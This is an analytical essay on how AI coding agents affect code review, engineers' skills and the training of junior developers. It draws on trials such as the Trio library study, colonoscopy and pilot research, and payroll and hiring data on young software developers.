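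Some projects cope by not reviewing every change. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites research by Duma and colleagues, who found that many AI-generated changes received no review. Automated agents did a substantial part of the reviewing that did happen, and people often steered the agent that wrote the code instead of inspecting the code independently.

*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that having people review agents' code is a dead end, because human review can't keep up and people reading a change on a screen are badly placed to find subtle errors in plausible code. The argument about volume is strong. The one about errors is harder to assess without good data on how many errors reviewers catch, and even a reviewer who misses many is useful if she catches some that nothing else would. Review also spreads knowledge of the code through a team, so a team that stopped reviewing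 would need another way to do that.

### What AI reviewers can do

The main response to the bottleneck is to have AI do the reviewing. At Anthropic, Claude reviews every proposed change. The company found that this review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

Those bugs had already got past the company's checks at the time, so the figure shows roughly what share of the errors that people miss a second checker would catch. Catching a third of them is valuable, but if nothing else changes, it offsets only a 50% increase in the number of changes a team merges, because two thirds of 1.5 is 1. The increase at Anthropic was much larger, with engineers merging eight times as many lines of code.

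The share could be different for new code. People may have written much of the code behind the older incidents, while Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code and may overlook the kinds of mistakes it tends to make. But later models may be better reviewers. The figure also doesn't show how many false alarms engineers would have had to check.

When an AI reviewer finds a real error, it can usually explain it. In the tests in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, AI reviewers that correctly rejected a faulty program identified the planted fault 99.5% of the time. But the reviewers also rejected correct programs 195 times, and in 117 of those cases their proposed fix changed how the program behaved, so an engineer who accepted every suggestion would have risked breaking working code. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the literature, concludes that AI is better at finding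 bugs than at fixing them, and weakest at establishing which of its findings are real.

AI reviewers' comments also cover a narrower range of topics than people's. Zhong and colleagues found that over 95% of the AI comments concerned defects in the code or improvements to it, while people also commented on testing, asked questions to understand the change and shared knowledge. When developers adopted an AI's suggestions, the code's length and complexity increased more than when they adopted a person's.

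### What remains for people

People still have to supply the rules that aren't in the code, such as the fuel reserve times in Zietsman's experiment. In another of his tests, a program called for maintenance only when a plane had reached both its flight-hour and flight-cycle limits, although either should have been enough. AI reviewers did worse when they couldn't infer the rule from the code. Someone who knows the rule can write it down for the AI, but first has to realize that the AI needs it.

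People also decide which warnings to act on, and someone has to be responsible for the result. Rahman and colleagues found that 29% of respondents said unclear ownership was a reason to pause reviewing an AI-written change, twice the share for human-written changes. An engineer who can't explain a change is less able to repair it when it fails.

Finally, people have to check the AI reviewer. Suppose it approves 1,000 changes a month, ten of which contain serious errors. An engineer reads a random 50 of the approved changes. Even if she catches every serious error in the changes she reads, she has only about a 40% chance of finding any that month. If she is out of practice and catches half of the errors she sees, the chance falls to about 22%. In most months she would find no serious errors, and she might conclude that the AI reviewer was reliable.

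The paradox of supervision therefore remains when engineers hand supervision to an AI. The engineer no longer has to find every error in the agent's code, but she needs much the same skill to judge how many the AI reviewer misses. She also gets less practice, because the AI removes the ordinary errors and shows her where others are. She has to find errors without help only in changes that the AI has approved.

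A company can learn something about how well its AI reviewer works without anyone reading code, by counting the failures customers experience. Anthropic could test its automated review against past incidents in this way. But the company gets this evidence only after the harm is done, and a security hole may cause no visible failure until somebody exploits it. The company could also test the AI reviewer with planted errors, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest for people, instead of waiting for real ones. Planting realistic errors requires knowing the code well, but a few specialists could do this for many teams, and the company could pay them to stay in practice.

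## Whether people learn less with AI, and lose skills they had

AI could stop engineers from gaining skills or make them lose skills they had, and researchers sometimes mistake evidence of the first for evidence of the second. For example, *Agents That Teach* (2026) cites a trial as evidence of skill atrophy, but the developers in it were learning a tool they had never used, so they had no skill with it to lose.

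### Learning a new library with an AI assistant

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) report a randomized trial they ran with Anthropic's support. They recruited 52 people who wrote Python at least once a week, most of them professional or freelance developers, and randomly gave half an AI assistant. Everyone had to learn Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once, such as waiting for replies from many servers.

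Participants had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. They first wrote a timer that printed each passing second while other parts of the program ran, then a function that fetched records and handled missing ones. The assistant, a chat window running GPT-4o, could see the participant's code and write a complete solution on request. Everyone received written instructions and could search the web, and Shen and Tamkin told them all to work as fast as they could.

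Afterwards everyone took a quiz without AI. It had 14 questions, worth 27 points, on finding errors in code, working out what code does, and explaining the library's main ideas. Shen and Tamkin left out questions on writing code because an engineer can easily correct a syntax error with a search. The quiz therefore tested the kind of knowledge a supervisor needs.

On a 27-point scale, people with AI scored 4.15 points lower on average (p = 0.01). Anthropic gives the averages as 50% with AI and 67% without, a gap of 17 percentage points, although 4.15 points out of 27 is about 15. Since 50 is about a quarter less than 67, saying the AI group scored "17% lower" understates the gap. The difference was about three quarters of a standard deviation (d = 0.738). If scores follow a bell curve, a random person from the group without AI would outscore a random person from the AI group about 70% of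 the time. With only 52 people, the true gap could plausibly be from about one point to seven.

AI didn't save a significant amount of time on average. The group without AI learned more, even though four of its 26 members ran out of time on the second task, which everyone with AI finished. The main trial may understate the time AI saves at work, because Shen and Tamkin added hints about Python syntax so that it would measure learning about Trio. In an earlier pilot with 20 people and no such hints, those with AI were significantly faster, partly because the others struggled with ordinary syntax.

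The gap was largest on debugging questions and smallest on reading code, possibly because people without AI ran into more errors. The median person had three errors without AI and one with it, and people without AI had many more errors involving Trio itself. Fixing those requires understanding how the library decides what to run and when. Shen and Tamkin think that solving such errors taught people to debug. This is plausible, but they did not plan the breakdown by question type in advance or vary how many errors people met.

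More than half of the participants had at least seven years of coding experience, and the AI group scored lower at every level of experience. Learning less with AI is therefore a concern for senior engineers too, because they have to learn new tools throughout their careers.

People who used AI seem to have noticed that they were learning less. Those without it rated their own learning higher, and one person who used it admitted getting lazy about reading the introduction to the library. In Anthropic's 2026 survey, by contrast, most Claude users said they learned more with AI, but some may have been comparing using AI with not attempting the task at all.

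### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings of the AI group and sorted people by how they had used the assistant.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it fix or check their code again and again | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
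| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

The people who had AI write all the code finished fastest, about three and a half minutes sooner than the average person without AI, but they scored much lower than people who asked for explanations. This suggests, but does not prove, that asking for explanations protects learning.

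But only access to the assistant was randomly assigned, and people then chose how to use it. As *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) points out, the trial shows that AI caused the lower average score, but its comparison of ways of using AI is only descriptive. Someone who already understands similar libraries can ask a good question about concepts and would probably do well on the quiz anyway, while someone who is lost may paste in one error after another. That confusion could explain both how she used the assistant and her low score.

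The groups are also tiny. The 86% comes from two people, so one different person could have changed it a lot. The ten people in the other two high-scoring groups did about as well as people without AI, so their habits, if they helped, may only have kept AI from lowering their scores.

### What an hour with a chat assistant leaves open

The session took about an hour, and participants took the quiz right after the tasks. A month later, the gap might be larger, if people remember what they struggled with, or almost zero, if everyone has forgotten Trio. Participants also had little reason to learn a library they might never use again, whereas an engineer who needs it for work may pay closer attention, with or without AI. And the trial had no group that got help from a person, although a colleague can also solve a problem before the learner has understood it.

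The assistant was much less capable than a coding agent. Participants had to decide what to ask and put the answer into their own file. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning further, since agents require even less of the user.

Shen and Tamkin also had trouble keeping people from using AI. In one early pilot, 35% of the participants assigned to work without it used it anyway, and in another about 25% did, despite stricter warnings. Shen and Tamkin changed recruitment platforms and used screen recordings to check for AI use. Developers in METR's second trial also refused to work without AI, so this reluctance is evidently not unusual.

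### Understanding code that an agent wrote

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a web game, a variant of tic-tac-toe on a larger board. They randomly gave each student either an agent that edited the code directly or a chatbot that could not see the code and offered only general snippets of up to five lines. Students with the chatbot had to write the program themselves or adapt the snippets.

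Students who used the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements, but then did much worse on questions about their own code, which they had to answer mostly from memory. When both groups had to add features without the agent, those who had used it did not do much better, although they started from better code. Among students whose first versions were equally good, those who had used the agent did worse.

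Students who knew more about web programming understood their code better, whichever tool they used. But with the agent, their websites were no more accurate than those of students who knew less. So a manager who looked only at the finished websites could not have told which students understood their code.

Some of the gap may matter little for supervision. Balepur and colleagues asked, for example, which functions existed in a student's code, and a reviewer can look that up. Agent users did worse on three of the four kinds of question, but not on predicting how the website would behave if a given piece of code changed, which is probably the closest of the four to what a reviewer does.

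Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, measured the share of errors that people catch. Their 35 participants were students, academics and professional developers. Each wrote one short piece of Java alone and another with an AI chat assistant, and read the description of a third task without writing any code for it. The researchers then planted four errors in each piece the participant had produced, and five in a ready-made solution to the third task. Participants did not know beforehand that they would have to look for errors.

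| Code | Planted errors found | Average time spent looking |
|---|---|---|
| Written alone | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s |
| Written with AI | 80% | 2 min 33 s |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s |

At these rates, people would miss 20 of 100 errors in code written with AI, compared with about 12 in code they wrote alone. But AI also saved participants an average of ten minutes of writing, and they needed only half a minute more to look for errors. They could have spent some of the saved time studying the code, but most apparently didn't, since the recordings show no obvious increase in checking and ten people said they had checked the AI's code only superficially.

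The 80% figure may be too high for real work with agents. Participants had working code before the researchers planted errors in it, so they could sometimes notice that a line had changed. They said they had remembered the original for 59% of the errors they found in their own code and 34% of those they found in code written with AI. An agent's mistake is there from the start, so the engineer has no correct version to remember. She is then more like the people who read unfamiliar code and found two thirds of the errors. They also knew there were errors to find, which a reviewer usually doesn't.

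Both experiments concern how well people know a particular piece of code, not their general skill. An engineer who barely knows a file can spend an afternoon studying it, but will learn much only if they are already skilled. Results also differ between studies. Oertel and colleagues cite a study of 21 people that found no major difference in understanding with and without AI, though the people who let AI steer their work struggled once they no longer had it.

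### The missing test of experienced engineers

No sound study seems to have tested experienced engineers without AI after they had relied on it for a long time. Vella and Blincoe surveyed engineers twice but did not test their skills. In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), engineers reported that when they used AI, they were less likely to break a large problem into parts before coding, or to step through code line by line with a debugger. This supports the premise that engineers lose practice when they delegate, but it doesn't show that they had become worse at either activity. According to the study, nobody knows whether breaking problems down is an important skill for directing AI.

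A good test of whether engineers get worse at catching errors would give the same engineers code with planted errors of equal difficulty every few months and compare their results with those of engineers who still write code by hand. But the few who still do so may be unusual in other ways. A company could avoid this problem by randomly choosing some of its engineers to work without AI one day a week. If they kept catching as many errors while everyone else caught fewer, the company would have evidence that the skill atrophies and that regular practice can prevent it. It could also have the others practice without AI for a month and see how quickly they recovered.

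Until somebody does this, the closest evidence comes from professions that automated part of their work earlier.

### Doctors who look for growths with AI

The most widely discussed case is colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. An AI system can mark suspicious spots on the video during the examination. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centers that introduced such a system in late 2021. After that, the date of an examination determined whether the AI was used, so the doctors still did some examinations without it.

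The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations (226 of 795) in the three months before AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of the examinations they performed without AI (145 of 648) in the three months after. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of those 648 patients. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had been practicing for almost 28 years on average.

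The study was not randomized, however, and more than the use of AI changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its screening program in January 2022, which freed the centers to take patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. Busier doctors may have hurried, and Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. The later patients were slightly younger, which lowers the chance of finding an adenoma, but more of them were men, which raises it. After the researchers adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding one were still 31% lower.

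Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of the later examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months before. Their own searching may have deteriorated so much that AI could not make up for it. Or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, in which case part of the fall in detection without AI had nothing to do with skill. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes a professor of clinical AI who also warned against attributing the fall to AI alone.

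*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) also objects that two secondary measures did not fall significantly, which it argues is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. This is a good point about advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, because the doctors found as many of those as before. It is weaker for the total number of adenomas, which fell by about a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43 per examination. That drop was proportionally as large as the one in the main result, and it narrowly missed statistical significance.

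Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over decades. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI may become less motivated and focused when it is off. In a letter, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors shift their attention to other parts of the job when a tool reliably takes over one part. They consider this harmless as long as hospitals ensure that doctors can still manage when the tool fails. Replying to this letter and other criticism, three of the study's researchers called the study "hypothesis-generating" and asked for proper trials.

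A later study from Norway found no loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI, and counted those in which the doctor found a growth of at least five millimeters.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
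|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly better or worse after using AI than before. But the result for experienced doctors is compatible with a fall to roughly 23%, so it doesn't rule out a loss almost as large as the one in Poland. These doctors also found no more growths with AI than without it, so they may never have come to rely on it.

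The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their work without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may therefore be temporary. If so, it is more like a lapse of attention than a lost skill, and an engineer might recover soon after she starts working by hand again. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found only one study, the Polish one, with direct evidence that clinicians lose skill after using AI.

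The doctors' situation is closest to that of an engineer who reads a change while an AI reviewer marks suspicious lines. She might search the unmarked lines less carefully, as the doctors may have done with unmarked areas once they got used to markers on the screen. The comparison fits delegation less well, because the doctors still performed every examination themselves, while an engineer who hands a feature to an agent may do none of the work until the review. She gives up more practice than they did, so even a firm finding that the doctors lost no skill would not show that she will keep hers.

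AI that points things out might even help beginners learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with this kind of AI later did better on measures of quality than doctors who trained without it. But the study compared only six doctors and did not assign them at random.

### Pilots who let the computer navigate

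Airline pilots have supervised automation for decades. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator and took away different parts of the automation. The pilots had flown almost 18,000 hours on average.

Most of the 16 pilots could still fly by hand and mostly kept to their course and altitude, although only two said they practiced at least sometimes with the autopilot and related aids off. They had more trouble holding the right speed during the climb after an abandoned landing, when there is a lot to do at once.

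The pilots did much worse when they had to navigate without the flight computer, something none of them practiced. Fifteen of the 16 could still tune the older navigation equipment, but the pilots often lost track of where they were and what came next. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, six then flew the wrong heading, and three descended too low. Only one pilot got through this part without a significant error.

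Casner and colleagues also made instruments fail and secretly switched off the warnings. Almost every pilot noticed that something was wrong. But when one altimeter lagged behind the true altitude, five pilots did not compare it with the others in the cockpit, and all five strayed from their assigned altitude. When the airspeed readings failed, 15 of the 16 pilots flew on until an alarm warned them that the plane was close to stalling.

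The pilots took these tests only once, so nobody knows how well they would have done earlier in their careers. Unreliable airspeed might confuse any pilot, however much they practice. Better evidence of atrophy comes from a 1971 experiment, described by Casner and colleagues, in which people learned to fly on instruments and were tested again after four months without flying. Their control of the aircraft held up well, but their memory for procedures and other mental skills had declined significantly. Those people had stopped flying, though, while airline pilots and engineers who delegate still do their jobs.

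Writing code is mostly thinking, so the fact that pilots keep their hand-flying skills doesn't mean engineers will keep their ability to write code. Malouf found that he could no longer write a solution he could still have taught. A pilot working out why two instruments disagree is a better comparison for an engineer working out why a program gives a wrong answer, because both have to keep track of a system that something else has been running. If the comparison holds, debugging is among the skills engineers should worry about most, and they report using the debugger less when they work with AI.

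Engineers have some advantages over the pilots. They can stop and think, run the program again or look something up. Many also still debug sometimes when an agent gets stuck, whereas the pilots never practiced navigating the old way.

### Practice, explanations and predictions

The most obvious remedy is to work regularly without AI. Bainbridge proposed something similar for plant operators, and van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to schedule periods with the AI switched off and to record doctors' results with and without it separately. None of the studies of engineers tested whether working regularly without AI preserves their ability to find errors.

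The pilots' results suggest that the kind of practice matters. Those who said they had practiced handling puzzling instruments in their airline's training did no better when the instruments failed. Casner and colleagues suspect that the training covered only a few familiar failures. An engineer who repeats standard coding exercises may have the same problem. She would probably do better to choose a different real bug each week and find the cause herself before asking an agent. If that takes an hour instead of 20 minutes, she spends an extra 40 minutes, which is less than 2% of a 40-hour week.

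Another option is to keep using AI but make it do less. The chatbot in the trial by Balepur and colleagues made students write the code themselves, and they understood it much better as a result. They also finished more slowly and less accurately, and one called the chatbot "totally useless". Students who had used the agent knew that they understood their code less well but still preferred the agent, so people may not choose a tool that does less.

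*AI Cosmos* (2026) tested a milder restriction by randomly assigning 54 learners to three assistants. One had no restrictions. The other two were not allowed to give complete solutions, and one of these also let learners write and run code as part of an exercise. Among learners who knew less at the start, those who could run code in the exercise improved by 28.4 percentage points, compared with 26.0 and 21.8 for the other groups. With only 17 to 19 learners per assistant, these differences could be due to chance.

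The evidence on asking AI for explanations is contradictory. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, people who asked for them were among the highest scorers. Among the agent users studied by Balepur and colleagues, the six who asked the agent to explain the code understood it least, with an average score of 64%. Neither result shows that asking caused the difference, since people may ask because they are curious or because they are confused. An explanation also helps only if the person reads it, and one participant in the Trio trial regretted not taking the time to read them.

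Slowing down alone does not seem to be enough. Some people in the Trio trial typed out the assistant's code by hand instead of pasting it. They took about as long as people without AI, but scored no better on the quiz than people who pasted. Reading each edit may be more useful. Students who accepted the agent's changes one file at a time scored an average of 78%, against 62% for those who accepted changes automatically. The first group also knew more about web programming beforehand, which probably explains part of the difference.

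An engineer could also predict the answer before prompting, for instance by writing down where she thinks a bug is and comparing her guess with the agent's answer. None of these trials tested this directly. The closest evidence comes from nine students who worked out some of the technical details before telling the agent what to do. They scored 74%, while students who copied the task description into the prompt scored 65%. Both groups had started with about the same knowledge. Writing down predictions also gives the engineer a record of how often she is right, which could help her notice if her skill is fading.

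Expecting a test may also help. Oertel and colleagues cite experiments in which people who let a tool remember things for them did worse on a surprise memory test. The disadvantage almost disappeared when people knew about the test in advance, even though they still had to use the tool. A team could create a similar expectation by asking engineers to explain their agents' changes to a colleague, without notes, before merging them.

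## Whether junior engineers still get the training a supervisor needs

Many of today's senior engineers learned to judge code by fixing small bugs and building simple features early in their careers. Agents can now do much of that work. Even if today's supervisors keep their skills, the next generation may never gain them. Bainbridge reported the same concern about industrial plants in 1983. The engineer Hochstein (2026) applies it to software in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, writing that if the industry stops hiring junior engineers, it will eventually have no senior ones.

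Fewer engineers could get the training a supervisor needs if companies hire fewer beginners, or if they hire beginners but let agents do the tasks those beginners would have learned from. Employment data are evidence only about hiring.

A fall in hiring would take a long time to produce a shortage of supervisors. A hypothetical profession in which 1,000 beginners start each year, can supervise after eight years, and then work for another 30 would have 30,000 supervisors. If companies hired 20% fewer beginners for four years and then returned to 1,000 a year, it would have 800 fewer supervisors, a loss of less than 3%. If the cut were permanent, the number of supervisors would stay the same for eight years, then fall by 2,000, or about 7%, over the next ten. Worse training could do more damage than lower hiring, because it would affect everyone who starts.

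### Young developers in payroll data

The most detailed employment evidence comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for US firms. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used its records to follow 3.5 to 5 million workers a month until June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks AI could affect.

Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the most exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had also risen by 10% (89% of its starting level instead of 110%). Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

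The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people into jobs exposed to AI. Young people already in those jobs did not leave or lose them more often than young people in other occupations.

Software developers are in the group most exposed to AI. ADP Research reports that employment of developers aged 22 to 25 was 20% lower in July 2025 than at its peak in late 2022. That figure is a simple fall from a peak, unlike the 19% gap. In July 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* still showed large declines for these developers and growth for older ones.

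Job advertisements show a similar split. *Young workers were sold the idea that AI would let anyone do the job* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that postings for beginner developers fell by 27% in four years while pay for senior developers jumped. *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that US software listings overall have risen by 15%, led by senior and AI-related roles.

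Survey data give weaker support. *Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026) found no effect on unemployment in the most exposed occupations. It found a 14% relative decline in the hiring of 22-to-25-year-olds, but this was barely statistically significant.

### Interest rates, over-hiring and degrees

The sharp rise in interest rates in 2022 is another possible cause, because it made it more expensive for companies to expand. But when Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for how strongly interest rates affect each occupation, the gap between the occupations most and least exposed to AI stayed at about 18 percentage points. The gap also kept growing long after rates had peaked.

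Over-hiring explains part of the fall in software postings better than AI does. Companies hired heavily during the pandemic, and software postings on the job site Indeed peaked in early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released (Hollingsworth and Forster, 2026, *As the coding boom fades, computer science grads focus on AI skills*). The four-year fall in beginner postings therefore probably starts near the top of a boom. The boom also drew many students into computer science, which helps explain why about 7.1% of recent computing graduates are unemployed.

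Figures from the investment firm SignalFire (2025) also suggest that the decline began before AI could do much coding. Large technology companies hired 25% fewer new graduates than in 2023, and over 50% fewer than in 2019. So their hiring in 2023 was already at least a third below its 2019 level, two years before Claude Code came out.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap remains when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations. This is good evidence that over-hiring in technology doesn't explain the whole pattern among young workers, but it isn't evidence about software jobs, which the test excludes.

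Of the controls, education changes the results most. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, so anything else that hurts young graduates would look like an effect of AI. Controlling for the share of graduates in each occupation cuts the gap from 17.9 to 9.1 percentage points. With all the main controls, the gap is 8 points, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from a 19-point fall to a 3-point rise.

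However, this control may also remove some of AI's effect. Colleges teach written knowledge, which AI models also learn from, so AI may hurt young graduates because of what they studied. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree. They present their results as descriptive and don't claim to have measured AI's effect.

The timing of the decline suggests that it has more than one cause. With the broadest set of controls, it became statistically significant only in 2024, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab thinks other factors probably caused the earlier part. AI has probably reduced the hiring of junior developers since then, but nobody knows by how much.

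### Junior hiring at Anthropic

Anthropic's own records give a closer view of why a company hires fewer beginners. 박정환's *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study by Wilmers and colleagues, gives these figures for March 2025 to June 2026:

| Share who were junior | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| New hires in technical departments | 27% | 9% |
| All staff in technical departments | 21% | 14% |

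In April 2026, about a third of managers in machine learning and a fifth of those in software engineering said they had cut hiring because of AI. The junior share hardly changed in nontechnical departments.

These are shares of a fast-growing workforce. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) points out that the company tripled in size. If its technical departments tripled too, then for every 100 people they had at the start, the number of juniors rose from 21 to 42 and the number of more senior people from 79 to 258. In that case, most of the newcomers must have learned their trade at other companies.

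Wilmers and colleagues report that Anthropic's hiring managers now put more emphasis on autonomy and judgment, and less on technical expertise and implementation. Co-founder Jack Clark gave a similar reason for hiring experienced people, saying that "the returns on intuition are much greater than before" (quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore*). But engineers have traditionally gained intuition and judgment in the junior jobs that Anthropic now offers less often.

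Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring; Experts Question the Report* (2026) describes researchers' doubts about Anthropic's motives and framing shortly before its expected initial public offering. The doubts apply more to Anthropic's explanation than to the hiring shares, which are easy to count.

### More work for engineers, less for beginners

In *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) are cautiously optimistic about demand for engineers. They divide software work into deciding what to build, building it, and delivering the result. AI greatly reduces the time spent on building, but they argue that better models alone won't automate the other two parts.

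An invented example shows how demand could hold up. Suppose each feature takes ten hours to decide on, 20 to execute and ten to deliver, and AI cuts execution to two hours. Because features are now cheaper, the company builds 18 a month instead of ten.

| Invented month | Features | Deciding | Executing | Delivering | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10 | 100 hours | 200 hours | 100 hours | 400 hours |
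| With AI | 18 | 180 hours | 36 hours | 180 hours | 396 hours |

The company needs almost as many hours of work as before to build 18 features. It would have needed only 264 hours for 12, so the argument depends on how much more software customers want. Even with 18 features, execution work falls by 82%. Hochstein notes that junior engineers typically carry out well-defined tasks, so they could lose most of their work while demand for engineers as a whole hardly changes.

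Much of Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence concerns layoffs. When the payments company Block announced 4,000 job cuts in February 2026, its founder attributed them to AI, but the company had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under financial pressure. New York State asks companies to indicate when AI contributed to a mass layoff. By late May, only one had done so, for 46 of about 25,000 workers. Companies may have reasons not to disclose AI's role, but such a low figure would be surprising if AI were causing a wave of layoffs.

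Narayanan and Kapoor say that AI affects employment mainly through slower hiring, so the absence of layoffs doesn't mean that a first job is as easy to find as before. They planned a later essay on why individual careers might still be rocky. They also cite a survey of over 1,000 executives in which 21% had made large staff cuts in anticipation of AI, but only 2% had done so because of AI they had put to use. Some companies may likewise have stopped hiring beginners before agents could do their work.

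If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, companies will still need people who can decide and deliver. Most people who can do so now spent years executing first. Strong demand would therefore make a future shortage of experienced engineers more serious, unless beginners can learn these skills another way.

### What people expect for juniors

In Anthropic's 2026 survey of Claude users, over a third of respondents thought a junior colleague had a more than 60% chance of losing their job within a year. Only 10% thought they were likely to lose their own. Early-career respondents were the most worried about losing their jobs.

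Payroll data show that young workers in jobs exposed to AI have not been leaving them at a higher rate, which suggests that layoffs are not the problem so far. The survey asked people about their colleagues, so it leaves out beginners who never got a job.

Senior engineers also worry about training. Thoughtworks' *The Future of Software Engineering* (2026) summarizes a June 2026 retreat in Switzerland for senior technologists and executives. What the consultancy calls an "apprenticeship crisis" came up independently in several sessions. Participants feared that if senior engineers work only with agents, juniors will lose the hands-on experience through which engineers have always developed judgment. They were not describing a measured loss of skill.

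### The case that juniors learn faster

AI could also make a better teacher than a busy colleague. Junior engineers can use it at any hour, ask basic questions without annoying anyone, and have the same code explained in several ways. One senior engineer at Anthropic thought that juniors who asked Claude got better answers and learned faster, and most respondents to the company's 2026 survey said they learned more with AI.

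A beginner with an agent can also attempt larger projects. She might build and launch a whole application in her first month, and so make decisions about design and users that earlier beginners faced only after several years. If supervision is mostly a matter of making such decisions, she could be ready for it sooner.

The trials of learning give this view limited support. People who used AI learned less on average, although some who asked for explanations did well. No trial has followed junior engineers long enough to see which of them become better supervisors. A senior colleague's opinion of a junior is also weak evidence, since a junior with an AI agent can produce good work without understanding it.

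Where beginners work may affect the training they get. Hollingsworth and Forster report that computing graduates are increasingly finding jobs at smaller businesses, which often want help working out what to do with AI. Jack Zemke, who had sent out hundreds of applications, got his first job at a civil engineering firm that wanted an AI "evangelist". A graduate in such a job may get plenty of practice at deciding what to build. But if the firm has few experienced programmers, there may be nobody to notice the faults in her work, and she will have only AI to learn from.

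### Who pays to train a beginner

Even companies that expect a shortage may not want to train beginners, who take up senior engineers' time and may leave once they are useful. In the past, beginners' simple work covered much of the cost of training them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI may be automating the easily checked tasks that used to justify hiring beginners, and cite economic models by Ide and by Garicano and Rayo.

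The invented figures below are for one beginner who needs two years of training.

| Over two years | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Her pay | $160,000 | $160,000 |
| Senior engineers' time spent teaching her | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Value of her simple work | $180,000 | $100,000 |
| Net cost of training her | $20,000 | $100,000 |

Her work loses value because the company could have an agent do most of it cheaply, even after paying somebody to check the result.

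Suppose a trained engineer who stays brings the company $120,000 more than it pays her over the following years. If half of trainees leave as soon as they are trained, the company gains an average of $60,000 per trainee before training costs. That is $40,000 more than the $20,000 it cost to train someone before AI, but $40,000 less than the $100,000 it costs with AI. The share of trainees who must stay for the company to break even rises from 17% to 83%.

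Training the junior engineer would still benefit the industry, since it costs $100,000 and some employer gains $120,000. But if she leaves, that gain goes to a competitor that paid nothing for her training. Each company would therefore rather hire engineers whom others have trained, and if every company does this, no junior engineers get trained.

Beginners could share the cost by accepting lower pay. In the example, a pay cut of $20,000 a year would reduce the cost of training to $60,000, and the company would break even again. So far this doesn't seem to be happening on a large scale. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the change for young workers has been mainly in the number of jobs, not in base pay. Many beginners couldn't afford such a cut.

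Faster learning would help more. If AI halved the training period, and with it every cost and benefit in the table, training would cost $50,000 and the company would make a profit even if half its trainees left. AI could also make a beginner's work more valuable. KRS's *AI could change how businesses recruit junior software developers* (2026) points out that in three company experiments with AI assistants, less experienced developers gained the most. But those developers used code completion. If a senior engineer could give the work directly to a capable agent, the company has to ask what a beginner would add.

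The cost of teaching may also rise. At Anthropic, agents spend most of their time waiting for people, so several agents may sit idle while a senior engineer teaches a junior. If the cost of teaching rose from $40,000 to $60,000, the company in the example would break even only if every trainee stayed.

### What companies have tried

KRS, a software company in Cape Town, has run a graduate program built around AI, and its first group finished in 2026. KRS argues that companies confuse inexperience with a lack of ability. It has a commercial interest in this argument, and finishing the program doesn't show that graduates can find errors in an AI agent's work.

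Thoughtworks suggests "mob-pairing", in which several people work on a task together, and "learning checkpoints", at which a team checks that people understand the work. Teaching in groups also lowers the cost. If one senior engineer in the example could teach four beginners at once for the cost of teaching one, training each beginner would cost $70,000 instead of $100,000. That is still more than the $60,000 the company expects to gain, so the company would also need to keep more of its trainees.

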